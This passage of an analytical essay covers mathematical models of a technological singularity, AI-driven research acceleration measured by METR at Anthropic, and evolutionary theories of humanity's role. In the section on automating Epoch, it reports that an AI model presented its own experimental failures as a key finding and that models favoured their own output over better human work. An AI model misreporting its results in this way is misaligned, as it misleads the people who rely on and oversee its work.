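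The human role ends abruptly in this model. AI never improves if I starts at zero, but once A reaches I, the human term drops out of the equation and removing people has no effect. Kendiukhov concedes that the change could be more gradual, since people working with chess programs have outperformed both people and programs working alone.

Whether the second stage ends in a singularity depends on how much a cleverer engineer helps. Kendiukhov writes the general case as dA/dt = F(A). The time that A takes to become infinite is the area under the curve 1/F(A), from the starting value of A upwards, and there is a singularity if that area is finite, as it is for any power of A above 1. But suppose progress depends only on the logarithm of the engineer's intelligence:

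dA/dt = kA ln A

Using a logarithm removes the singularity, as it does in the population equation. Progress under human engineers does not show which case will apply, because their intelligence is constant and the curve is exponential either way.

Random shocks make prediction harder still. In one set of simulations without shocks, the singularity came after 25 periods. When shocks were added, it came at widely different times, such as 26, 85 or 180 periods, and in some runs it didn't come within the 200 periods simulated. Kendiukhov also found that volatile hyperbolic growth can look exponential, so a trend that looks exponential does not rule out a singularity.

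In all these versions, A grows by the same percentage every year while I is constant. This assumption is generous because it means a fixed group of engineers never runs short of good ideas.

### People and machines side by side

An illustration with invented numbers shows what happens when people and AI work together and the difficulty of finding ideas can vary. Let A be AI capability, H a constant amount of human effort, and c the research effort that each unit of capability supplies:

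dA/dt = (H + cA)√A

The bracketed term is the total research effort. The factor √A means that each unit of effort achieves more as AI improves, perhaps because one discovery provides tools for the next.

Start with A, H and c all equal to 1, so that people and AI contribute equally. If u stands for √A, the equation becomes

du/dt = (1 + u²)/2

and its solution is u = tan(t/2 + π/4). The tangent goes to infinity when the angle reaches π/2, so A becomes infinite after π/2 time units, or about 1.57.

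If we remove the people by setting H to 0, the equation becomes du/dt = u²/2, which gives A = 4/(2 − t)², and A becomes infinite after 2 time units. This removes half of the initial research effort but makes the singularity come only 27 per cent later. If we keep the people and instead remove the AI researchers by setting c to 0, A equals (1 + t/2)² and never becomes infinite, so in this equation humans affect when the singularity happens but not whether it does.

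Their effect on the timing depends on how capable AI is when they leave.

| AI capability at the start | People's share of the research effort | Time to infinity with people | Time to infinity without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99% | 2.94 | 20 |
| 1 | 50% | 1.57 | 2 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.199 | 0.200 |

Weaker returns to research change the outcome. Suppose that ideas get harder to find as AI improves, so that we divide by √A instead of multiplying by it:

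dA/dt = (H + cA)/√A

When H is 0 and c is 1, A equals (1 + t/2)², the same curve that people produced on their own in the earlier version. After 100 time units, A is about 2,600, compared with about 2,680 when H is 1. A keeps growing in both cases but never reaches a singularity, even though AI does nearly all the research.

The outcome depends on the power of A outside the bracket. If that power is above zero, there is a singularity. If it is zero, growth is exponential, and if it is below zero, growth is slower than exponential.

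### Returns to research and the supply of experiments

Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden tried to estimate this part of the equation in a 2025 paper for Forethought, a research organisation. They describe the returns to research with a number r, which is how many times AI software doubles in efficiency when the total research effort to date doubles. If r is above 1, progress speeds up once AI does all the research, even on a fixed stock of chips. If r is below 1, progress slows down. In the first illustration above, r is 2, and in the second it is two-thirds.

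Davidson and Houlden thought r could plausibly be above or below 1. They also included a ceiling on how efficient software can become, so efficiency in their model never becomes infinite. They estimated about a 60 per cent chance that automated research would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would compress more than ten years into that time. They acknowledged that guesswork strongly influenced these figures.

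Researchers also need compute to test their ideas, and a shortage of it could hold AI back even if AI supplied unlimited labour. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which the rate of software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Ten times as much labour with the same compute then makes progress only 3.5 times as fast. If we leave out the people and raise the bracketed term in the first illustration to the power 0.55 to represent a fixed supply of compute, the singularity comes after 20 time units instead of 2.

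The result is different again if labour and compute are poor substitutes, like the tasks in Aghion and colleagues' model. Extra labour eventually adds nothing because no compute is left to test the extra ideas, so the bracket can't rise above some maximum, and even the version with strong returns has no singularity. Davidson has argued that more capable AI researchers could get more out of a fixed supply of compute by running smaller experiments and stopping unpromising ones early. That would delay the bottleneck, but by how much depends on whether small experiments predict results at full scale.

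### The acceleration at Anthropic

Some measurements were published in late 2026. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, examines whether AI is speeding up research at the company that makes the Claude models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

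METR tracked progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the unreleased models make a large difference. From public models alone, one could argue that scores jumped once and that the pace did not change lastingly.

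METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. He adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers.

Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said this was to protect confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR disclosed the redactions and wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. The redactions matter most for the question of returns. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check the part of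 the assessment that would best show which kind of equation applies.

Tadepalli disputes the figure of 80 per cent. If AI makes researchers more productive, their employer has a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments, because they will have more ideas to test. Counting this extra compute reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. This compute is separate from the training compute that METR considered, which is used to build the models. By Greenblatt's formula, doubling the rate of progress takes 3.5 times as much labour if compute for experiments is fixed, but only twice as much if that compute doubles too.

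Part of this disagreement is about what counts as a cause. If Anthropic bought more compute because AI had sped up its researchers, AI was partly responsible for the purchase. The distinction still matters for forecasts, because an acceleration that depends on buying chips will slow when money or chips run short, however good the AI researchers become.

Two other METR projects tried to measure the labour term more directly. Anthropic had reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–24. From this, Kwa (2026) calculated that coding agents had more than doubled each researcher's effective output, assuming the new code was as good as the old and no more verbose. The estimate is far below eightfold because coding is only part of the job. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

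METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment that avoids the problem of counting code. METR randomly assigned participants to one of two Claude models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours of active work to make a training program run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Random assignment makes it easier to credit the difference to the model. But the experiment covered only one task, with an obvious measure of success that people had chosen beforehand.

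None of these results shows whether the acceleration will cause further acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared how well linear, hyperbolic and other curves predicted data not used to fit them. Three of four capability measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which the paper attributed to reasoning models, systems that work through a problem at length before answering. Such an invention can speed up progress once without making it continue to accelerate.

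In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates that simply extending the trend gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. A doubled growth rate is consistent with compounding, but it doesn't imply a singularity. In Kendiukhov's logarithmic case, the growth rate doubles as A rises from 10 to 100, but A remains finite at every date.

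Anthropic's safety policy sets a warning threshold that is crossed when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI automation is a plausible cause. Cotra read METR's findings as showing that Anthropic had crossed it. A few days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had, citing what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but calls it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

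### Goals, judgement and the decision to continue

Adding H to cA assumes that human and AI effort differ only in amount. Tests on real research work suggest that they still differed in kind in late 2026. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, graded six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and were poor at picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

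*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round of the same project, in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models. It allowed them too little text to work with, so 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer, and it then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A count of research effort would include this experiment, but it added no knowledge until a person noticed the flaw. The boundary between human and AI work is moving, however. Epoch AI dropped one task, making basic charts, because a model could usually do it acceptably at the first attempt.

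If AI needs people to judge its results, human effort belongs outside the bracket, as a multiplier:

dA/dt = H × A × √A

With A and H at 1, this becomes infinite after 2 time units. With H at 0.1 it takes 20, and with H at 0 there is no progress. The earlier conclusion that humans affect only the timing therefore depends on the plus sign, and so on the assumption that AI can do every part of the research without them. Epoch AI's results are evidence against that assumption for 2026 models, but they can't show how long people will remain necessary.

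The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman expects people to remain necessary for the foreseeable future. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), he accepts that AI can improve algorithms, including some that train AI, but observes that people supply the objectives. He asks what objective would have led a machine to discover calculus or quantum mechanics, and lists abilities that standard intelligence tests miss, such as choosing worthwhile goals and knowing when to abandon them.

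This describes well what H leaves out, but it is a weaker argument that AI can't acquire it. Evolution had no objective for discovering calculus either, yet it produced brains that discovered it. Klainerman might not accept the comparison, since he doubts that physical processes fully explain the mind. Progress can also speed up a great deal without a new paradigm, and METR's measurements suggest it already has. His objection is more relevant to how far self-improvement can go than to whether it has begun.

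People also decide whether the research continues. Mowshowitz, who thinks the present course will probably end very badly, stresses that the companies could choose to stop or that others could stop them. Setting H to zero in the first equation represents researchers who go home and leave the machines running. A halt would instead set dA/dt to zero whatever the values of H and A, and the equation has no term for the executives or governments who could order one.

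## The argument that these models leave the human role unclear

The equations for self-improving AI have no term for a decision to stop, and this is one case of a wider complaint. Someone could master all five kinds of model, from population curves to self-improving AI, and still not know what part people play in a singularity or what would happen to them afterwards. As an argument, the complaint runs as follows:

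1. Each model tracks an aggregate, such as population, milestones, energy flow, output or AI capability.
2. Up to the singularity date, the same curve is compatible with human extinction, replacement by machines, a merger with machines, or a slowdown that leaves humans in place.
3. The equations have no solution after that date.

Therefore, nobody can learn from these models what humans are for or what becomes of them.

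This version of the argument is a reconstruction, because the closest sources each make only part of the case. The Philosophers' Magazine's *will technology help us transcend the human condition* says most bluntly that we have no idea whether people will merge with machines and master the universe, vanish from the Earth, or become slaves of their machines. But it discusses the singularity in general, not equations. In *Explaining Technology*, Koppl, Cazzolla Gatti and colleagues (2023) said their own model of technological change would stop applying at a singularity. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* quotes their remark that a technological singularity "could be heaven, hell, or something else altogether". Sandberg reports Kay Hamacher's complaint that the models of Vinge, Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec are too coarse because they ignore competition, coordination problems,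 resource allocation and sociology. The inference from these gaps to an unclear human role has been added in this reconstruction.

The conclusion also combines two claims, one about what people contribute to the process and one about what happens to them. A model can be informative about one but not the other.

### What the models track

| Kind of model | What it tracks | What people do in it | What follows about people later |
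|---|---|---|---|
| Milestone curves | Dates of events | Nothing, though they choose the events | Nothing |
| Chaisson's energy measure | Energy flow per gram | Use energy | Nothing |
| Population equations | Number of people | Multiply | At most, how many there are |
| Economic growth models | Output, technology, compute | Work, invent, consume, have children | Wages and shares of income, if property rights hold |
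| Self-improving AI | AI capability | Research | Whether progress needs them |

All five models track some total, so the first premise is true of each in a weak sense. It is a serious criticism only where the total hides what people do, as the totals for milestones and energy do. The population total partly hides it, because the equation counts people and makes growth depend on them, but their cooperation appears only in the accompanying argument.

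A later model reduces a detailed account of human behavior to one number. *A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History* (2018), by the economist Roger Koppl and three colleagues, attributes the Industrial Revolution to the human habits of tinkering, talking and trading. Its equation represents all this by P, the probability that a combination of existing goods yields a useful new one. The paper also discusses rulers who seize what others make, and retells a Roman story about a craftsman who showed the emperor an unbreakable glass cup. After confirming that nobody else knew the secret, the emperor had him killed to protect the value of gold. In the model, the craftsman raises P and the emperor lowers it. Even a very low P eventually leads to an economic take-off, so the emperor can only delay it.

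People can also appear purely as a drain on growth. Sandberg includes a standard model in which industries buy from one another, invest in equipment and deliver the rest of their output to households. If a single industry uses up half its output in production and needs two units of equipment for each extra unit of yearly output, then households taking 40 per cent of output leave 10 per cent for investment, which allows growth of 5 per cent a year. If households take nothing, growth is 25 per cent. The model leaves out that most people want an economy to grow so that households can have more.

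The claim that the human role is unclear is weakest for the fuller economic models and the models of self-improving AI. In Kremer's model, people invent things, and in Restrepo's they do particular kinds of work until compute can replace them. Kendiukhov's model is an exception, since he deliberately left out economic and demographic variables and kept people only as engineers of constant intelligence. But Ray Solomonoff's 1985 model gives people control over money as well as research. According to Sandberg, it treats computer science as a community of humans and AI, in which the number of humans is fixed. Spending on computers adds AI researchers, and the larger the community, the faster computing power gets cheaper. The singularity comes after about 4.6 years if spending is one unit of money a year, 11 years if it is a tenth of that, and 21.5 years if it is a hundredth. If spending is zero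 from the start, the equation gives no growth. The model can therefore represent a decision not to build AI, although Solomonoff assumed a constant rate of spending and did not specify who sets it.

People could also matter by causing delay. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), published by Forethought, examines how long each AI system takes to produce its successor. It proves that if this time never falls below some minimum, there can be no singularity, however large each improvement is. In a speed explosion, for example, each doubling of capability takes half as long as the last. If people spent a week checking each new system, infinitely many doublings would take infinitely long, so there would be no singularity. But once the design time became negligible, capability would still double about once a week, which would be fast enough to cause upheaval.

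### One curve, several futures

Johansen and Sornette provide good evidence for the second premise. After fitting their curve to population, economic output and share prices, they "attempt to guess" what might come next. In their gloomiest scenario, a severe recession accompanies the slow death of the Earth, and wealthy communities hide in fortresses. In another, industry adapts to nature and people come to value knowledge and art above material wealth. In a third, people colonise other planets, perhaps after evolving to cope with space, and growth might accelerate towards another singularity centuries later. The curve gives no reason to prefer any of these scenarios, so Johansen and Sornette judge between them using other evidence, such as environmental treaties and the growth of wind power.

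They also fit the slowdown in population growth into their theory, arguing that friction and limited size smooth out every real singularity, so the slowdown may mean that the transition has begun. This is reasonable physics, but if both acceleration and slowdown are signs of a coming change of regime, it is hard to think of a population record that would count against such a change.

Adding variables can narrow the possibilities. Sandberg describes a 1979 model by Rein Taagepera that links population, technology and non-renewable resources. Growth is hyperbolic at first. If resources then run short, population levels off and probably declines. If recycling becomes important before that happens, and while the population is still small, hyperbolic growth continues for longer. If the population becomes large while resources remain, growth is doubly exponential, which is extremely fast but never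 infinite. The early curve is the same in all three cases, but measuring resources and recycling could help tell them apart. The model still describes people only by their number, so it can't show whether people or machines run the world.

Economic models can distinguish some of these futures. Sandberg summarises the economist Robin Hanson's model, in which computers at first complement skilled workers and raise demand for them. As machine intelligence gets cheaper, it replaces workers, and wages fall with the price of computers. Whether people's average income rises then depends on whether they keep a constant fraction of the economy's capital. Suppose output grows a thousandfold and nearly all of it goes to the owners of capital. Humans would earn a hundred times the whole of the old output if they owned 10 per cent of the capital, but only a tenth of the old output if they owned a hundredth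 of 1 per cent. Total output follows the same curve in both cases, so the premise is true of the curve but not of the model, which includes ownership. An economist would still have to predict ownership by other means.

An outcome can also fit a curve without being likely. The Philosophers' Magazine calls it "equally possible" that people will merge with machines or that machines will take over, but not knowing which will happen doesn't make the two equally likely. Evidence other than the curve can help in judging what is likely. Long before November 2026, for example, demographers saw from birth rates that population growth was slowing.

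### After the singularity date

The third premise is correct for a continuous hyperbola. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* points out that the solution does not exist after t*. The formula gives negative numbers for later dates, but these lie on a separate branch of the curve, which the growing quantity never reaches.

Grout (2018), in *The Singularity Isn't Simple! (However We Look at It)*, uses a similar curve, y = 1/x, to question whether "singularity" is the right word. He suspects that people confuse uncertainty with discontinuity. We can follow the curve towards zero from either side but can't pass through, whereas people's lives have no such gap. If a technological singularity happened overnight, Grout writes, most of us would probably still wake up the next morning, perhaps in a very different world.

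Other equations in this literature continue past the singularity date. Kapitza's population levels off, Modis's logistic curve continues to produce milestones, and models with fixed time steps always stay finite. Chaisson's measure is not an equation for growth, so the premise doesn't apply to it. But these exceptions still leave the human role largely unclear, because they describe only aggregates. For example, Kapitza's 14 billion people could be governing themselves or living under the control of machines.

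The gap may also begin earlier than the premise implies. The pattern has to break before t*, so the equations may not hold in the period just before that date, when people's position would probably be changing fastest.

### What a term for people leaves out

Even a model with a term for people represents only some of what they do. Braga and Logan (2017), in *The Emperor of Strong AI Has No Clothes*, object that believers in the singularity ignore most of human intelligence, including curiosity, imagination, emotion, purpose, values and humour. They draw on the media theorist Marshall McLuhan, who held that we can understand a figure only against its ground, the surroundings in which it operates. For Braga and Logan, logic is the figure, and experience and purpose are part of the ground. They also distinguish knowledge, which helps people achieve their objectives, from wisdom, the ability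 to choose objectives that fit their values.

This criticism applies even to the models that represent people best. In Kremer's equation, a person who invents a vaccine and a person who invents a weapon can raise the level of technology by the same amount. The equations for self-improving AI leave out the choice of goals that Klainerman stresses. If choosing goals is an important part of the human role, none of the five kinds of model represents it well.

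Braga and Logan also claim that no computer can ever match human intelligence, because computers have no sense of self. Progress in AI since 2017 has made that claim much harder to defend, but their objection to the models doesn't depend on it. If machines acquired imagination and purposes of their own, an equation that included only research effort would omit them too. Braga and Logan concede that they chose the qualities on their list subjectively, so the list doesn't establish which human abilities a model ought to include.

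A related difficulty is what the variable for AI capability should represent, which *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls "remarkably unclear". Researchers disagree about what intelligence is, and even if they agreed, they would still have to decide how to measure it. In chess, the paper's example, programs have improved along a roughly straight line in Elo ratings, the usual measure of a player's strength. But Elo ratings are logarithmic, so the same progress is exponential when measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent. When AI overtakes people in one of these models, it does so on a scale the modeller chose, which need not mean that AI can do everything people do.

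A more radical objection is that no variable could represent a human being. Kirilenko (2020) contrasts the philosophical idea of the technological singularity as the final stage in the formation of the posthuman with an opposing idea of the human being as a singularity. Philosophers often use "singular" for something unique that is more than an instance of a type. If people are singular in that sense, an equation in which they are interchangeable leaves out what makes them human.

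However, the two ideas concern different questions. Every person may be unique, but a census can still count them correctly, and an epidemic can still kill them. Uniqueness may be a reason to care what happens to each person, but it does not help predict whether people will survive or identify what they contribute to technological change.

### Replies to the argument

A growth model need not be a theory of human destiny, because a large-scale trend can be stable even though it results from many free decisions. Critics often accuse singularity theorists of technological determinism. Sandberg answers that population models also leave out the details of individual lives, yet nobody calls them "biologically deterministic." He adds that a model's predictions may matter less than how it makes its assumptions explicit and shows the effect of changing them.

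Johansen and Sornette defend aggregates with an example from engineering. A material under stress develops many tiny cracks, which make noise. Studying each sound closely is of little help in predicting when the whole piece will fail, but adding all the sounds together works much better. This is a good reason to use totals to estimate the date of a change of regime. But an engineer can predict when a beam will break without knowing where the pieces will land, and predicting what will happen to people is more like the second problem.

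Some modellers never tried to explain what role humans would have. Kendiukhov aimed to predict the time of the singularity and described the event only qualitatively. *A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History*, by Koppl and his co-authors, says it is hard to tell whether a change of regime would be "doomsday or something less dire", and takes on what it calls the relatively easy task of explaining the past. It would be unfair to fault these models for lacking a theory of the human future. Chaisson does not have the same defence, because he used his curves to argue that people should not halt the growth of machines.

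Saying nothing about the period after the date is also more honest than inventing a forecast. In *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, Bellina and colleagues describe many predictions about what follows the singularity as closer to philosophical speculation. They add that their own models can't predict a change of course because they leave out the external limits that would cause one. This is a good defence of the modellers' conduct, but it accepts that the models leave people's fate unclear.

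Vinge claims that nobody can know what lies beyond the singularity. If he is right, the complaint is pointless, because no model could make the human role clear. In an argument Sandberg quotes, Vinge says that animals often adapt no faster than natural selection allows, while people can run through possibilities in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that did this at much higher speeds would create a world as different from the human past as humans are from the lower animals. An animal can't understand human affairs, so people presumably couldn't understand that world either.

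The goldfish comparison is weaker than it looks, because a goldfish can't reason about abstract things at all, whereas people can reason about minds and societies unlike their own. They might miss most of what mattered in a superhuman civilisation and still work out that it needed energy, or that rival groups within it would have reasons to bargain. If people could know nothing about such a civilisation, they would also have no reason to prefer one way of building superhuman machines to another. Vinge did not consistently hold the strong version of his claim, since he described several possible fates for humanity. He later gave more credence to a milder version, though his intuition still favoured the strong one.

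Unpredictability doesn't require superhuman minds. Sandberg describes Hamacher's model of a market in which the quantity on sale sets the price and the price then sets the next quantity. For some supply and demand curves the market is chaotic, so small errors grow exponentially. If an error doubles every round, an uncertainty of 0.1 per cent exceeds 100 per cent after ten rounds. Nobody could forecast such a market for long, but it is clear what buyers and sellers do in it. Vinge's claim could therefore justify a model that omits people's fate, but not one that omits what they do before the singularity.

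### How much of the argument survives

The argument holds fully for the milestone curves and the energy measure. The works that present them discuss what people do and what may happen to them, but nothing in the mathematics supports one view over another. The argument also holds for the population equations, except on the number of people. The original hyperbola makes growth depend on that number, and the later versions predict what it will be.

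People's contribution is clear in the best models of growth and self-improving AI, so the argument fails on that point. Anyone can remove the human researchers from the equations and calculate the effect, or find the conditions under which their work stops mattering. These calculations may rest on bad assumptions, but they are definite enough to be proved wrong. The argument is partly right that the models leave people's fate unclear. The economic models give conditional answers, such as that people grow rich if they keep their share of capital. Whether the conditions will hold depends on law and political power, which the equations mostly leave out.

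To answer the rest of the argument, a theory would have to identify something people do in the transition, show whether anything else could do it, and explain what happens to people afterwards. Being necessary at one stage does not guarantee them a place in the next. If people are to remain, the theory has to explain what the new system would still need from them, or who would have the power and motive to keep them.

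Several evolutionary theories try to define the human role by treating humans as a link between two eras of evolution, as parts of a global brain, as partners with AI in a new kind of individual, or as makers of their own successors. An analogy from biology would not be enough to support any of these theories, because old units survive as parts of new ones in only some biological cases. Each theory would need evidence about which kind of case humans resemble, such as evidence on whether machines are becoming able to maintain and reproduce themselves without human help.

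## Humans between two eras of evolution: Panov's question of what is carried over

Alexander Panov, the physicist who compiled the Moscow list of milestones, has also tried to work out what might follow its last entry. With three other Big Historians, David LePoire, Andrey Korotayev and Leonid Grinin, he describes humanity as a possible link between two eras of evolution. In this transitional-stage account, humans are the stage through which one evolutionary level gives rise to the next, and their task is to build the next level or become part of it. What happens to them afterwards depends on whether the new level includes them.

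### Two arms and the joint between them

Panov and colleagues divide the history of the universe into two "arms". The first runs from the Big Bang to galaxies, stars and planets, and it slows down. Many of its events took place in the first three minutes, while galaxies took far longer to form. The second arm covers life, humans and civilisation, and it speeds up. Panov and colleagues think this arm is within a few decades of a singularity, where its pace can't keep rising. They ask whether a third arm begins there, perhaps one that slows down again, but caution that the trend may change before any singularity happens.

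They find that in both arms evolution never makes a complex system from scratch but combines existing ones. Quarks joined to form protons, protons and electrons formed hydrogen atoms, and atoms gathered into stars. The first living things contained complex organic molecules. Simple cells combined into more complex cells, those cells formed bodies, and individuals formed societies. In each case the old units remain as parts of the new ones, which makes the link between the levels strongly conservative.

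The exception is where the two arms meet. Life needs carbon and other heavy elements, which stars make and supernova explosions scatter. But a carbon atom doesn't contain a star, and once it has left the star, it can become part of a dust cloud, a planet or an animal without depending on the star any longer. This link is weakly conservative, because the old units produce the new ones but aren't needed to sustain them.

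Even the production of carbon depends on an apparent coincidence. Two helium nuclei can fuse into beryllium-8, which falls apart almost at once. A third helium nucleus can fuse with it before it decays only because carbon has an excited state with almost exactly the right energy. Panov and colleagues say that without that state, stars would never have made the heavy elements. They compare the fit between the two arms to that of a key in a keyhole. They wonder whether the next joint will look equally artificial, and whether humans have a "duty" to arrange it.

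### Humans as stars

If machines begin a third arm, people might be to them what stars are to carbon. Panov and colleagues think this depends on whether strong AI, meaning AI that surpasses human intelligence in every respect, is possible. Such an AI could develop itself, since it would surpass the people who had managed to create it. It could then evolve in complete isolation from humanity, and the link between the two would be weak.

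If strong AI is impossible, AI will have to work in symbiosis with human minds. People and machines would then be strongly linked subsystems of a single "super-system", which Panov and colleagues think already seems to be forming. They classify the link as strong in one other case, where strong AI exists but for some reason does not want to leave.

The ability to develop itself would not be enough to make a machine independent of people. It could design better chips than any engineer and still need people to mine the materials, run the factory and repair the power lines. To do without them, it would need its own industry as well as intelligence.

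A weak link doesn't require strong AI either. Carbon can exist without a star, though it is not superior to one. Similarly, machines that could build and repair themselves might continue without people even if they remained worse than people at many things.

Treating AI that needs people and AI that chooses to stay as the same kind of link also hides a large difference for people. They have some bargaining power if AI can't work without them, but if it only prefers to have them around, they depend on that preference lasting.

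Being part of the new system also doesn't guarantee good treatment. Stars, for example, form mostly from hydrogen and spend most of their lives turning it into helium. But the old system can survive even if the link between it and the new one is weak. A massive star destroys itself when it scatters its heavy elements, but galaxies go on making new stars, partly from the debris. The comparison with stars therefore fits both a future in which humans die out and one in which they live alongside machines that ignore them.

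The strength of a link also depends on which units one compares. A carbon nucleus consists of the protons and neutrons of three helium nuclei, so the link is strong at that level, even though the nucleus does not contain a star. Similarly, an AI trained on human writing carries over human language and ideas, but not humans themselves. That might be acceptable to someone who mainly wants human culture to survive, but it would not help people who want to stay alive.

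### One exception among eight

Panov and colleagues describe seven steps in which old units became parts of new ones and one, from stars to heavy elements, in which they did not. If we treat the coming transition as one more step in evolution, seven of the eight precedents suggest that humans will remain as parts of what follows. If we treat it as a transition between two arms of evolution, the only precedent is the step from stars to heavy elements, and the stars did not become parts of what they made. Nothing in this history shows which comparison is right.

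A single case can show that weak links are possible, but not that they are typical of the joints between arms. Other examples of weak links in biology suggest that the two kinds can coexist. Cyanobacteria, the microbes that first filled the air with oxygen, made animal life possible without becoming part of animals. Some of their relatives moved into the ancestors of plant cells, where their descendants still capture sunlight. Others still live on their own in ponds and oceans. Humans could have a similarly mixed future, with some people inside a human–machine system and others outside it.

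The two arms are partly a finding and partly a way of sorting events. The first arm slows down for a known physical reason. Structures such as atoms could form only as the universe cooled, and in its early history its age had to quadruple for its temperature to halve. The evidence that the second arm accelerates comes largely from lists of milestones, which have selection problems. The apparent switch from slowing down to speeding up also comes partly from a change of subject, from the whole universe to a single planet. Stars went on forming while life evolved on Earth.

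Leonid and Anton Grinin (2023) divide the same history differently in *Evolutionary Phases of Big History*, alternating five main phases with five transitional ones. The transitional phases include the chemical evolution that preceded life, a "biosocial" phase in which animals began to live in societies, and the emergence of humans. The Grinins added them to narrow the gaps between the main phases and to show how evolution follows several routes before one leads further. Social insects, for example, developed complex societies long before primates did, but only the primate route led to human society.

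They call a route like that of the insects a lateral line. It produced many thousands of species that continue to evolve, but it did not lead to a higher level. This suggests a future for humans that the contrast between strong and weak links leaves out. People might continue as ants have done, without joining or producing the next level, while something else takes evolution further.

The Grinins also propose a rule of payment for progress, under which some older organs, functions or whole systems disappear when a new quality appears. They count a change as evolution only if its overall balance is positive, but accept that selection may eliminate some systems. So even if the next phase counts as progress on their definition, it need not be good for humans.

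Grinin and Korotayev have since redrawn the scheme. Their version in *Introduction. Megaevolution* includes viruses and "hypothetical posthuman phases", and they suggest that one could discuss further transitional, lateral and perhaps even main phases. The ease of adding phases suggests that this is a sorting scheme. Such schemes can still be informative. Mendeleev used the gaps in his periodic table, which also sorted the elements, to predict ones that chemists later discovered. The arms don't yet support a comparable prediction about people, since they allow for humans as parts of the next level and for humans left behind by it.

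### What survivors would have to be like

In his work on extraterrestrial life, Panov approaches the human future from the other side, by asking what a civilisation must be like if it has already survived a singularity. Panov (2015), in *Post-singular Evolution and Post-singular Civilizations*, calls the singularity "a crisis of crises", a period in which crises caused by technology come so close together that the old pattern of development has to end. He argues that a civilisation can get through it only if it greatly strengthens four kinds of restraint:

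- It must deter aggression, because its weapons keep getting deadlier.
- It must limit consumption and use resources efficiently.
- It must overcome the self-interest of companies and states, since the crises are global.
- Its concern for the environment must become a social instinct.

Panov calls this change "humanization", a term he uses for any cultural limit on destructive technology, including fines and prisons as well as ethics. He expects the survivors to extend these limits beyond their own planet, an attitude he calls exo-humanism. He sees early signs of it in the sterilisation of spacecraft bound for Mars and in the decision to destroy the Galileo probe in Jupiter's atmosphere so that it could not contaminate the moon Europa. He also mentions a Russian woman who unsuccessfully sued NASA for moral damages after it fired a projectile into a comet.

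Panov argues that if civilisations of this kind exist, they must have restrained themselves quickly and thoroughly, but he says it is unknown whether ours will do so in time. He also thinks a highly humane society could not be crudely aggressive towards others, but this is doubtful. In *Mega-History and the Twenty-First Century Singularity Puzzle*, the social psychologist Akop Nazaretyan (2017), whose work Panov relies on, notes that Europe was relatively peaceful between 1648 and 1914 while the rest of the world served as an outlet for its aggression. A civilisation could survive by keeping order at home and still be dangerous to its neighbours. It could also pass Panov's test if it were a harsh dictatorship or consisted entirely of machines.

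Panov does suggest that people might later contribute their culture. He expects science eventually to run into a crisis, as discoveries cost more, results slow and the public loses interest in paying for them. Civilisations might then seek new knowledge in one another's messages. Physics and mathematics would be of little use, because every advanced civilisation would already know them. History, literature, art and religion would be more valuable. Each civilisation would pass on what it received, so records of vanished civilisations could circulate indefinitely in what Panov calls a galactic cultural field, a level of organisation above society.

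In this future, humanity may be carried over as an archive. It could have a lasting place in the cultural field after every human had died, much as ancient Rome has a place in modern culture. The field is highly speculative, since nobody has yet detected a message. In a 2020 chapter on the same subject, Panov warns that reasoning from past patterns can suggest hypotheses about the distant future but can't prove them.

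### Nazaretyan's balance

Panov's confidence that restraint can grow comes from Nazaretyan's "law of techno-humanitarian balance". Nazaretyan's formula divides the quality of a society's cultural restraints by the power of its technology, so a society becomes more likely to destroy itself if its technology improves and its restraints don't. But more powerful technology also protects it against outside threats such as droughts and invasions.

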